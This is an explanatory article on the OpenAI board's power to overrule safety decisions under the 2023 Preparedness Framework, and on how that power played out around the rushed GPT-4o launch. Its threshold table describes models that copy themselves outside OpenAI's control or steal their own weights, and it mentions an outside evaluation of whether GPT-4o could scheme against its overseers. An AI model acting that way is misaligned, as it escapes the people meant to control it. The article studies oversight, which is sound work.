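# The OpenAI board's right to reverse safety decisions under the Preparedness Framework

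## OpenAI's board and the origins of the Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities in its AI models and deciding what safeguards they require. The company published the first version, labelled "Beta", on 18 December 2023. Under that version, the chief executive or a designee makes the decisions. The board of directors receives the reports and may reverse the chief executive's decisions. Reuters mentioned this power in its headline, *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023).

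The board was less than a month old when it gained this right, and two of its three directors were new. The previous board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost the struggle that followed.

### A nonprofit in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. By 2019 its directors had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they wanted, and they set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) described the subsidiary as a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, which was 100 times their investment for first-round investors, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. Microsoft became the main backer. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) put Microsoft's share of the operating company at 49%.

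Microsoft's stake gave it no control over OpenAI. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes how the nonprofit controlled the group through a management company it owned, OpenAI GP LLC. That company ran both the partnership in which employees and outside investors held their interests and the operating company below it, in which Microsoft had its stake. The nonprofit's board therefore governed the whole enterprise. This arrangement lasted until October 2025, when the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC (OpenAI, *Our structure*).

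The directors of 2023 had very wide legal powers. They owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people across a wide range of tasks) benefits all of humanity. The for-profit's operating agreement put that mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter from critics of OpenAI's later restructuring, quoted the agreement and described the board's position as full management control. By contrast, a majority shareholder can usually do little more than elect and remove directors. Fried and Reiter found no fiduciary duty that would have stopped the directors from harming investors for the sake of the mission.

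Investors could not vote out OpenAI's directors (Fortune, 2023). Bylaws from January 2016 allowed a majority of the board to add or remove members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*. Weiss (2026) cautioned in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that those provisions may not have stayed in force throughout, though the events of November 2023 suggest that a majority still had this power.

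The board faced two checks. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could also step in if the board neglected the nonprofit's charitable purpose.

OpenAI's board already had enough control to stop a product launch, since it could overrule or replace the chief executive. The Preparedness Framework added regular reports to the directors and a stated point at which they might intervene.

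### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On the morning of 17 November 2023 the board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, who chaired it; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. That day Sutskever and the outsiders removed Altman as chief executive and director, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Brockman resigned in protest. Fried and Reiter, working from press reports, listed worry about hasty commercial releases and personal friction among the likely motives. Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. The board instead appointed a new interim chief executive on 19 November, and Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. By the next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to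 follow the two men unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Within five days of his dismissal Altman was chief executive again, and all but one of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, was the only member of the previous board to remain. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined him as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. These three made up the board when the framework appeared in December. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. Altman did not regain his seat until March 2024, so for the framework's first three months the person who made the decisions was not on the board that could reverse them.

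Legal scholars disagree about what the episode shows. Fried and Reiter consider it a failure by the directors' own standard, because the board nearly destroyed the company and many of its most safety-minded researchers eventually left. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz are more sympathetic. They say the directors seem to have feared that they could no longer supervise their chief executive, and that if so, acting on that fear was their job. Weiss focuses more on influence over the board, arguing that people who supply a startup's money, computing power or expertise can sway directors who have formal control, because the directors may give way rather than watch the company fail.

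Weiss's argument bears most directly on a right to reverse decisions. The old board had used a stronger power, and nobody had shown that it lacked the authority, but it still could not keep its decision in place. The complaint about candor also matters, because directors cannot reverse a launch they have not heard about. Fried and Reiter cite reporting that the board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterward.

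### Why OpenAI formed the Preparedness team

Work on the framework had begun before the crisis. In July 2023 OpenAI and other leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments, and in late October, ahead of an international AI Safety Summit in Britain, OpenAI reported on its progress. Developers were then starting to write documents now called frontier safety frameworks. In these, a company that builds the most capable, or "frontier", models states in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for, what level of capability calls for safeguards or a halt, and who decides. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, published one in September 2023 under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. In its update for the summit, OpenAI (2023) said it preferred a different name because a better algorithm can make a model far more capable without much increase in scale, and the policy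 had to cover that case too.

The same update distinguished the planned framework from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with Microsoft that approved the release of models above a capability threshold.

To write the policy and do the testing behind it, OpenAI created the Preparedness team under Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the post announcing the team, OpenAI said it needed to answer how dangerous frontier systems are when people misuse them, what an attacker could do with stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever has them run it), and how a company should monitor, forecast and protect against dangerous capabilities. Another team, Superalignment, was already working on how people might control systems much smarter than themselves. Preparedness was to measure what current and forthcoming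 models could do when misused or acting on their own.

Mądry presented the work as an empirical program. On 6 December, he wrote in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum on AI, that OpenAI wanted to take the debate about catastrophe "beyond hypothetical scenarios". On publication day, Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) quoted him as saying, "We really need to have science."

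None of these earlier documents mentioned a role for the board of directors. The October announcements promised a governance structure for "accountability and oversight", and the Senate statement promised an internal advisory body. The board's power to reverse decisions came twelve days later, with the framework. This power may have been a product of the November crisis, but OpenAI had committed itself to some form of oversight before the crisis began.

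### What the beta framework covered

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers only catastrophic risk, defined as risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. It tracks four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN); persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, acquire resources and improve itself without human help. The Preparedness team also had to look for dangers outside these categories, which the document calls "unknown unknowns".

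Each category has four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. High and Critical matter most for decisions about a model, and a model reaches either level if it meets any of that level's tests.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Develops high-value exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out such an attack from a detailed plan | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity across all software, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
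| CBRN | Helps an expert develop a new type of threat, or enables someone with basic training to create a threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, enables anyone to create a known one, or completes the engineering work itself |
| Persuasion | Writes content as persuasive as a figure who can sway a whole country | Can persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
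| Model autonomy | Completes open-ended machine-learning tasks that mark a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and copies itself outside OpenAI's control, steals its own weights, or does AI research fully autonomously |

A model receives two scores in each category. For the pre-mitigation score, testers examine the model without safeguards, including versions trained further for the misuse in question, to see the worst case they know how to produce. They then repeat the tests with protections in place to get the post-mitigation score. OpenAI might train the model to refuse certain requests, remove dangerous material from its training data, or limit access to trusted users. Testing goes on before, during and after training, and a new round is due whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubles.

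The framework's two main limits apply to a model's score after mitigation. OpenAI may deploy a model only if it scores Medium or below, and may develop it further only if it scores High or below. Exceeding a limit in any one of the four categories is enough to block the model. A model that scores High before mitigation also requires tighter security against theft, even if safeguards would make it fit for release. OpenAI (2025) restated the development limit in February 2025, two months before a revised framework replaced the beta version.

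In the document's example, a newly trained model scores High in persuasion. OpenAI holds back the release, adds safeguards and tests again. The score falls to Medium, an outside auditor confirms the result, and OpenAI can release the model.

Real cases leave more to judgment. OpenAI called its own thresholds "speculative", and someone has to decide whether test results amount to Medium or High and whether the safeguards are good enough. Releasing a model only to trusted customers might count as sufficient mitigation, so a High model could reach some users without breaching the deployment limit. Work that makes a model safer may continue even above the development limit. A dispute about a release would therefore probably concern how to score a model or its safeguards much more than whether OpenAI had openly ignored a limit.

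The framework divides responsibility for safety decisions among four parties. The Preparedness team runs the tests, keeps the scores current and sends a monthly report to the other three. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose members Leadership appoints, weighs the evidence and recommends what to do. Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the decision. The board of directors oversees Leadership, receives the documentation automatically, and may reverse a decision or order a different course.

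In May 2024 the board formed a Safety and Security Committee, which later took on much of the oversight, but the Preparedness Framework still gave the board the right to reverse decisions. Judging whether that right has mattered in practice requires looking at particular releases and asking what OpenAI told the board, what the board could do, and what outsiders know about what it did.

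## How the December 2023 reversal right was meant to work

The board's right to reverse decisions rests on one sentence near the end of the beta framework, in the four pages on "Operations" that set out who reports to whom and who decides. OpenAI called Leadership the "final decision-maker" but gave the board an "option" to overrule it. The option was useful only if directors heard about a decision in time to change it, so the order of the steps is important.

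### From the monthly report to Leadership's decision

The Preparedness team's monthly report would cover the latest risk scores, signs of misuse, forecasts and any protective steps the team proposed. Mądry had only three colleagues for this work when the framework came out, but expected to expand the team to between 15 and 20 people, Axios reported.

OpenAI's accounts of the report's route differ. According to the Operations pages, the team sends it directly to the directors. According to the accompanying announcement, quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), the SAG reviews all reports and sends them "concurrently" to Leadership and the board. Mądry similarly said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases* that his team would report to the SAG, which would analyze the work and send recommendations to Altman and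 the board. The direct route would let directors read the testers' findings before a group appointed by Leadership assessed them. The Operations pages are the most detailed account and probably the best guide to what OpenAI intended.

When the evidence supported a change, such as a higher risk score, the Preparedness team would include a "case" for it in the report. That team or any other could also propose changes to the framework itself by supplying new wording and the evidence for and against it. The SAG judged the merits of each case, and its Chair made the final decision within the group. The Chair then forwarded the case to Leadership with draft next steps, such as approving a new score or speeding up security work, and the reasons for them. The Chair also shared the case with the board and the Preparedness team.

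OpenAI wanted the SAG to recommend measures "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while not compromising safety", and to treat a pause in development or deployment as a last resort. Leadership appointed its members and Chair in consultation with the board, and membership rotated yearly. Directors who relied on the SAG would therefore be getting advice from people who had been chosen by the chief executive and told to prefer mild measures where those were enough.

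Leadership then made the final decision and oversaw any safeguards. OpenAI specified that Leadership could decide without the SAG's participation, because the SAG did not have the ability to "filibuster", or block a decision by delaying its advice. Leadership could therefore act before the SAG Chair had forwarded anything, in which case the directors might not yet have the document that was supposed to alert them. OpenAI promised to record decisions and make them visible to the board, but set no deadline for doing so.

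The framework also had a fast track for severe risks that developed quickly. The Preparedness team could ask the SAG to process a report urgently, and the SAG Chair was to coordinate with Leadership on any immediate reaction. The directors had no special role. That makes sense if the urgent step is to shut something down, which shouldn't have to wait for a director. But OpenAI did not provide for an emergency board meeting if Leadership saw the same evidence and decided to continue.

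### What the board could do

After Leadership made a decision, the board could review it and demand further reports and information. Under the framework, the board "may" overturn the decision or order a different plan if this is "necessary". OpenAI did not define "necessary" or name anyone else to judge it, so the natural reading is that the directors decide. The word "may" means they were allowed, but not required, to intervene.

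The board could order a different course of action as well as cancel a decision. Directors who objected to a planned launch could require more tests, a later date or a release to vetted customers only. They could also intervene long before a launch, because OpenAI applied the same process to training runs. The board could also reverse decisions to keep training a model, accept a lower risk score or amend the framework.

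The board could also use the right to make OpenAI less cautious. If Leadership held back a model, the board could order its release, and if Leadership demanded stronger safeguards, the board could accept weaker ones. It worried Mowshowitz that the board could reverse decisions to halt as easily as decisions to proceed. The framework would still forbid the release of a model that scored above Medium after mitigation. However, changes to the scores went through the same decision process, so a board that wanted a launch could overrule Leadership on the score. Whether the right made OpenAI more cautious therefore depended on the directors. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman* described the new directors as much friendlier to Altman than the outspoken safety advocates they had replaced.

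Directors needed evidence to use the right well. OpenAI said they would receive appropriate documentation "without needing to proactively ask". It also said that reports and decisions would be visible to them and within the company, "with redactions as needed" to keep some research confidential. It is unclear from the wording whether those redactions applied to the directors' copies or only to those that staff could see. Redactions in the directors' copies could make it harder for them to judge a disputed test result.

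The board could also request an audit, in which qualified outsiders would check the Preparedness team's evaluations by reproducing the results or reviewing the methods. This let directors get a second opinion from people who did not work for the chief executive. But OpenAI said decisions about audits would follow the standard process, in which the SAG Chair makes a recommendation, Leadership decides and the board can overrule. Read literally, this would let Leadership turn down an audit the board had asked for, and the directors would then have to overrule the refusal.

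### Two examples in which the board does nothing

OpenAI ended the framework with two example scenarios, and the board has a part in each.

In the persuasion example, the SAG Chair accepts the monthly report's evidence for a High score. The Preparedness team consults other teams about safeguards, the SAG agrees to the resulting plan, and the Chair passes it to Leadership for a final decision. Leadership and the board receive all the documentation. Leadership approves the plan, and the board "does not overrule the decision". The retests, the outside audit and the approval to deploy come later.

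In this example, the board is mentioned when Leadership approves the safeguards but not at the launch, when someone has to judge whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI did not specify who approves the launch. The board could presumably reverse that decision too, but the example includes no step for bringing it to the directors.

The other scenario concerns cybersecurity and uses the fast track. The Preparedness team discovers a much more effective way to prompt a model. It forecasts that, with this technique, cyber risk will reach Critical within six months, once a new model finishes training. The SAG and the chief executive accept the forecast. Under the framework's limits, OpenAI must stop training that model until safeguards can keep the risk at High or below, and must strengthen security against anyone newly motivated to steal it. The chief executive approves a plan for the safeguards.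 The board again "does not overrule the decision". Monthly tests continue, and an outside audit must confirm that the safeguards are sufficient before development can continue.

In both examples, the testers find a danger, the SAG believes them and the chief executive takes the cautious course, so the board has nothing to correct. The examples show how a case moves through the company, but they are much less helpful for understanding the reversal right, which would matter most if Leadership rejected a warning. OpenAI gave no example of such a rejection, or of directors asking questions, calling a meeting or ordering an audit.

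### What the framework left unspecified

Leadership's decisions took effect without any action by the board. OpenAI set no waiting period between a decision and a launch, and no deadline for directors to say they would conduct a review or to finish one. It also did not require a review under any circumstances, even if a model scored High before mitigation, Leadership launched a model against the SAG's advice, or Leadership made a decision without the SAG.

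The framework also doesn't explicitly require every release to be submitted to the SAG. The decision process begins when someone submits a case to the SAG, and the cases OpenAI described involve new risk scores or changes to the framework. On a strict reading, a model that stayed at Medium could be released without a SAG recommendation, and the directors might learn of it from the next monthly report or from the news.

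The framework has no voting rule either, so Delaware law, under which OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, and the nonprofit's bylaws would apply. Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* makes a majority of directors a quorum and lets a majority of those present decide, unless the corporation's own documents provide otherwise. On the three-member board of December 2023, that meant two votes. The directors could meet by telephone, or act without a meeting if all three consented in writing. The framework also doesn't say whether a chief executive who sits on the board may vote on reversing his own decision. That omission became relevant only when Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

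An invented example shows how these gaps could combine. Suppose the board has three members, its next scheduled meeting is on day 50, and everyone follows the framework exactly.

| Day | Invented event | The board's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Preparedness team scores a new model Medium in cybersecurity after mitigation, but warns that the safeguards may be fragile | Directors receive the monthly report |
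| 8 | The SAG Chair recommends two more weeks of testing | Directors receive a copy of the case |
| 9 | Leadership rejects the recommendation and approves the launch | Nobody has to notify the directors that day |
| 10 | OpenAI releases the model | Directors can still reverse the decision, but the public has the model |
| 31 | The next monthly report describes the first signs of misuse | Directors receive the report |
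| 50 | The board meets and orders OpenAI to withdraw the model | The reversal comes after 40 days of public use |

The directors in this example had the SAG's recommendation on day 8, and two of them could have held a telephone meeting the next morning, subject to any notice the bylaws required. But they would have had to read the case promptly, suspect that Leadership might reject the advice, and know that a launch was close. OpenAI did not require anyone to tell them the planned launch date.

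Reversing a launch is also harder than preventing one. OpenAI could cut off access to a model running on its own servers, but this would not stop an attack that someone had already planned with the model's help. By day 50 customers might have built products on the model, and the directors would have to defend a public withdrawal. On day 9 they could have asked for a short delay that few outsiders would have noticed. Weiss argues that directors may give way to the people a company depends on. This argument is stronger after a launch, because more of those people have something to lose.

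OpenAI did not commit to announcing reversals. Staff might see the decision in internal records, but the public would not necessarily learn of it. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to commit to publishing the risk reports, which would at least have let outsiders compare them with the company's actions. Without such a commitment, the absence of any announced reversal is only weak evidence that the board never used its right. Directors could also have changed a decision by raising doubts in a phone call, leaving no formal reversal to record.

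### Approval before a launch

Under the beta framework, a launch could go ahead if directors were too busy or undecided to reverse it. OpenAI could instead have required the board's consent in advance, in which case their inaction would have delayed the launch. The Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran with Microsoft, already had this kind of role.

Mowshowitz proposed a much stricter system, in which a risky deployment, or a decision to continue development past a checkpoint, would need agreement from the Preparedness team, the SAG, Leadership and the board. Each would also have a "big red button" to stop everything in an emergency until there was time to think. He compared OpenAI's structure with the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers could advise against the launch but could not block it, and the people who decided were under political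 pressure. He did not want every disagreement to become a veto, and would have left reasonable decisions to Leadership.

Akash Wasil made a narrower proposal in *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. He thought OpenAI had given Leadership essentially all the power, apart from the board's ability to overturn decisions and perhaps remove the chief executive. He wanted the SAG Chair and the head of the Preparedness team to be able to block a model's development or deployment. He argued that if either of them saw an unacceptable chance of catastrophe, that would be a good reason not to go ahead, even if the chief executive considered the model safe.

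A reader replied to Wasil that giving a position a veto changes who is appointed to it. A company may prefer a compliant person for a job that can stop a launch, and an independent expert who has to persuade others could be more useful than someone with a veto who never spots a problem. This objection is serious at OpenAI, where Leadership appointed the SAG Chair. It applies less to a requirement for board approval, because the chief executive did not formally appoint the directors. But directors meet only occasionally and rely on staff for technical judgments, so if they had to approve every release, they might start approving releases without scrutiny.

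In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to getting its board's approval for changes to the policy and to giving the board its test results, though the approval requirement did not extend to each model release. Under OpenAI's beta framework, by contrast, a proposed amendment went to the SAG and then to Leadership for a final decision, which the board could reverse. On paper, Leadership could have weakened the reporting rules or deleted the reversal clause, and the change would have stood unless the directors objected.

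### Was it a veto?

News coverage in December 2023 often called the board's right a veto. Business Insider India's *OpenAI is giving its board veto powers over Sam Altman* (2023) went furthest, reporting that the board, not Altman, would have final decision-making authority. Thorbecke's CNN report, *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*, acknowledged Leadership's power to decide on releases but also wrote of the board "vetoing the deployment" of a risky model. SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) correctly said in its opening sentence that the board could overrule Altman, although it too called this a veto. Its headline wrongly gave that power to the safety team, since neither the Preparedness team nor the SAG could block anything.

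A veto usually stops a decision before it takes effect. The US president, for example, has a fixed period in which to reject a bill passed by Congress, and the bill is not law during that period. OpenAI's directors had no such period. If they reversed Leadership's decision before the launch, the result would be the same as a veto, and Bloomberg was right that they could "hold back" a model that Leadership considered safe. If they acted after the launch, they would be recalling a product. The right was also broader than a veto in one respect, because the board could impose a different plan, whereas a president who rejects a bill cannot rewrite it.

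There is a stronger case that the board had the "final say". Mowshowitz observed that, in theory, if one party makes decisions and another can overrule them, the second party is the one making the decisions. That holds when the second party knows about each decision and can overrule it with little difficulty. Mowshowitz doubted that these conditions would be easy to meet, and asked how OpenAI would keep the directors fully informed and whether they would feel able to press the "overrule button".

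Reuters was more exact, reporting that executives would make decisions and the board could reverse them. Axios likewise described a chief executive who decides and a board that can overrule him. Unlike "veto", these descriptions make clear that the decision comes before any reversal by the board. That order determines whether a model can reach the public before the directors have considered it.

### Whether the clause gave the board anything new

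There is a good argument that the board already had the right to reverse safety decisions. Under the Delaware Code, a corporation's affairs are managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors" unless the statute or the corporation's charter provides otherwise. The same section applies to corporations without stock, the usual form for a nonprofit. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide, explains that a board generally has the power and the duty to make business decisions for the corporation. A chief executive works under that authority. Because OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the companies below it, the nonprofit's directors could impose decisions on those companies too.

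On this view, OpenAI had only written down a power that its board already had under its existing structure. Gizmodo took this position when it reported that the directors could "still" overrule Altman. Altman had said in a June 2023 interview, quoted by Business Insider India, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." Directors who can fire a chief executive can ordinarily also tell him to postpone a product. Mądry told Bloomberg that the guidelines formalized many processes OpenAI already followed when evaluating its technology, although he was describing the whole framework, not this clause.

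If the argument is right, the clause could not limit the board either. The directors would not have needed to show that a reversal was "necessary", and they would have kept their legal authority even if Leadership had deleted the clause. That makes the amendment process less dangerous, but it also makes the announcement of a new safeguard less impressive.

Still, restating a power can change how people use it. Mowshowitz welcomed the clause because it gave directors explicit options other than firing the chief executive. The previous board could have reversed a particular decision, but it dismissed Altman, which put the whole company at risk. A written procedure makes a smaller intervention look like a normal part of governance, so a director could object to one launch without implying that the chief executive should be fired.

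The more substantial addition was that directors would receive risk reports and cases without having to request them. Delaware directors could already inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to their position, and *When May a Director Inspect the Company's Books and Records?* (Manwaring, 2016) described this access as "virtually unfettered" for a director with a proper purpose. But that right helps only directors who know there is something to look for. The previous board reportedly lacked that knowledge when ChatGPT came out, and Gizmodo connected the framework's monthly documentation with that board's complaint about Altman's candor.

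A written warning gives a director a reason to call a meeting and makes it hard to claim later that nobody mentioned the problem. A reassuring report can have the opposite effect, because the Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. A board that accepted a favorable assessment from the SAG would usually have little legal reason to question it, so the quality of the reports mattered at least as much as whether the board received them.

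That quality depended on people who worked for Altman. According to IBJ's *OpenAI lays out plan for dealing with dangers of AI*, Mądry was among a small group of OpenAI leaders who quit when the previous board fired Altman, and he returned when Altman did. The main source of the board's information had therefore sided with Altman in the board's most recent dispute with him. This is not evidence that Mądry would have withheld bad news, and he said he believed the board took the risks of AI seriously.

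The directors were also meant to receive information "without needing to proactively ask", but they could not count on a report every month. The SAG Chair, Leadership or the board could change how often the monthly report appeared, so Leadership could have made it quarterly on its own authority. The directors could have changed it back, but until they did, they would have had fewer chances to learn of a decision they might want to reverse.

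## The GPT-4o launch of May 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, five months after it published the beta framework. The model, built to power ChatGPT, accepts text, images, audio and video. In a July 2024 report reprinted by the Sun Journal, The Washington Post called GPT-4o the company's first big chance to apply the framework. Several people involved in the testing spoke to reporters, so an account from inside the company can be compared with OpenAI's own.

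### Altman's return to the board

Altman regained his board seat on 8 March 2024, two months before the launch. Three new directors joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The four joined Taylor, D'Angelo and Summers, making a board of seven.

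Altman, the chief executive, now sat on the board that could reverse his decisions, but his attendance did not change the number of votes a reversal needed. Under Delaware's default rules, a reversal needed four votes whether all seven directors attended or only the other six.

The other directors could still outvote Altman at a meeting, but his seat let him take part when they discussed his own decision. They would also now have needed his signature to reverse it in writing, without a meeting, because that required every director's consent.

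### Testing to a fixed date

More than 100 outside "red teamers", people who probe a model for harmful behavior, began working with early versions of GPT-4o in March. The Preparedness team's separate tests for catastrophic risk required a nearly finished model.

By April the team could see that time would be short. A representative of the team told the Post that he had discussed the problem with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They agreed on a fallback plan: if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before the launch the team held practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the SAG that it would have limited time to analyze the results. (The Post described the SAG as a "board of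 advisers", which readers could easily mistake for the board of directors.)

OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and the testers compressed their evaluations into one week to meet it. Before testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a party to celebrate the product. Three people familiar with the matter said some members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

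The Preparedness representative disputed part of this, saying a week was enough to complete the tests, but he admitted the timing had been "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its approach. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She added that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

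In September, the Wall Street Journal article *The Reason So Many Senior Executives Are Leaving OpenAI* (Seetharaman, 2024) reported complaints from current and former employees that OpenAI had rushed product announcements and safety testing. According to a summary of the Journal's findings, *OpenAI Facing Internal Conflicts Amid Sam Altman’s Push for Moneymaking Products*, researchers had nine days for GPT-4o's safety evaluations, worked 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. Altman wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which opened on 14 May. The two newspapers' figures for the length of the testing differ by only a couple of days, and the Preparedness representative confirmed the shorter one.

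OpenAI responded in Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024) that it had "followed a deliberate and empirical safety process" and had rated the model Medium, below the level that would have blocked its release. It also argued that safe use by hundreds of millions of people since May had confirmed its assessment. That use is decent evidence that GPT-4o was not catastrophically dangerous, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI tested it well, because a harmless model would have caused no catastrophe even if the testing had been poor.

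Complaints continued after Held promised more time. In October, *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reported a similar dispute over o1, OpenAI's next major model.

### The scores OpenAI published

On launch day OpenAI announced only that GPT-4o did not score above Medium in any of the framework's four categories. It published the individual scores 87 days later, on 8 August, in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards.

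| Category | Score | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | With ten attempts at each hacking challenge, solved 19% at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level |
| CBRN (biological threats) | Low | Did not improve people's ability to create a biological threat enough to reach Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium | Text beat professional human writing in 3 of 12 comparisons, though not overall; voice alone scored Low |
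| Model autonomy | Low | Completed none of 100 trials of tasks involved in copying itself and acquiring resources |

The overall score was Medium because the framework uses the highest score in any category. OpenAI described the persuasion result as "marginally" above the threshold between Low and Medium. The results were well below the High score that would have blocked the release.

According to the system card, the SAG reviewed the results and recommended rating GPT-4o, before any safeguards, as borderline Medium for persuasion and Low for everything else. OpenAI did not record who then approved the launch, or when. Altman and Murati appear in the card's credits under "Additional Leadership", along with many other executives, but the credits only list contributors. The card does not mention the directors receiving the results or reviewing the decision.

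Two outside organizations also examined the model. METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, ran it on 86 tasks and found no significant increase in the relevant abilities over GPT-4. Apollo Research tested whether the model could scheme against the people overseeing it and thought catastrophic scheming unlikely. Both results support the Low score for autonomy. But OpenAI brought in the two groups only after releasing the text version, so neither could have informed a board decision before the launch.

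### The later finding on persuasion

The Journal's most serious claim was that OpenAI found a problem after the launch. According to the summary of its report, later analysis showed that GPT-4o exceeded the company's standards for persuasion, and researchers worked on a fix while the public was using the model.

It is unclear which standard the model exceeded. If the first tests had suggested Low and the later analysis showed Medium, OpenAI had misjudged the score but had not broken its own rule, because the framework allowed it to release a Medium model. If the later analysis showed High, the launch would have breached the deployment limit unless safeguards had already lowered the score. The first explanation fits the system card much better, since the SAG rated the model borderline Medium even without safeguards.

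More testing time might not have solved the problem completely. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that the risk of persuasion and manipulation is hard to evaluate before deployment, and OpenAI dropped the category from the framework in April 2025. But some tests need more than a week. When OpenAI studied GPT-4o's voice, it surveyed over 3,800 people and questioned participants again a week later to see whether the persuasive effect had lasted.

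A higher score should have produced a new case for the SAG, with a copy for the board. The directors might therefore have had a second chance to intervene, after the model was already in use. No public account describes such a case or any board discussion of the finding.

### What the board could have known and done

If OpenAI followed the framework, the directors had received several monthly reports by May. Those reports might have included results for the earlier version of GPT-4o that OpenAI kept as a fallback. The results for the version it meant to launch came in the final week or so, and could easily have arrived between two monthly reports. The SAG Chair was supposed to send the board a copy of any case, but the SAG itself had little time. Even if everyone did what the framework required, the directors probably had a few days at most with the final scores. Whether they received any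 of these documents is not public.

Altman, who ran the company and sat on its board, certainly knew about the launch. By the Journal's account, he wanted the model out before Google's event. He could have told the other six directors about the date and the shortened testing, but there is no record of whether he did. His return to the board could have made it better informed than it had been in December, but it also meant that the director who knew most about the schedule had a strong reason to defend it.

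The board had the authority to act before 13 May, and the fallback plan gave it a less disruptive option than postponing the launch. Leadership intended to use the earlier version only if the tests found something alarming, but the directors could have ordered OpenAI to launch that version regardless and finish testing the newer one afterward. The company would have kept its launch date and still upstaged Google.

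The directors had longer to consider the voice features, because OpenAI initially released GPT-4o without its new voice mode and outside testing continued until late June. Any director concerned about synthetic voices, which can help criminals impersonate people, had weeks after the launch to say so.

No source records that the board reviewed the launch, asked about it or reversed any part of it. The board almost certainly did not cancel the launch, because GPT-4o came out ahead of Google's conference, as planned, and stayed available. Beyond that, the board's role is hard to determine, because several possibilities would have looked the same to outsiders. The directors may have read the results and agreed with Leadership, as they do in both of the framework's examples. They may have asked for the delay to the voice features, or they may have heard nothing until the model was public.

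The full board would have had to do this work itself, because OpenAI didn't form the Safety and Security Committee until two weeks after the launch. In its February 2025 account of its safety commitments, OpenAI gave that committee the job of overseeing major model releases.

### Mądry's reassignment and the questions from Congress

In July 2024, only seven months after the framework appeared, OpenAI moved Mądry from head of Preparedness to a research role focused on AI reasoning. The directors thus lost the person responsible for the reports they relied on. No public evidence links the move to GPT-4o. Tejal Patwardhan, whom OpenAI credited as the model's Preparedness lead, had worked on the tests and could provide some continuity.

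On 22 July five U.S. senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. Brian Schatz of Hawaii led the group of four Democrats and one independent, Angus King. They made twelve requests and set a deadline of 13 August. Citing the Post's article, they asked whether OpenAI let independent experts test its systems before release. They also asked whether it planned to include such experts in its governance, for example on the new safety committee.

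The senators did not ask whether the board had seen the GPT-4o results. The closest they came was asking what whistleblowing channels employees had and who received the reports. The framework's own reports came through the Preparedness team and the SAG, so a tester who thought the schedule was unsafe, and whose managers disagreed, would have needed another way to reach the directors, who had the right to reverse safety decisions.

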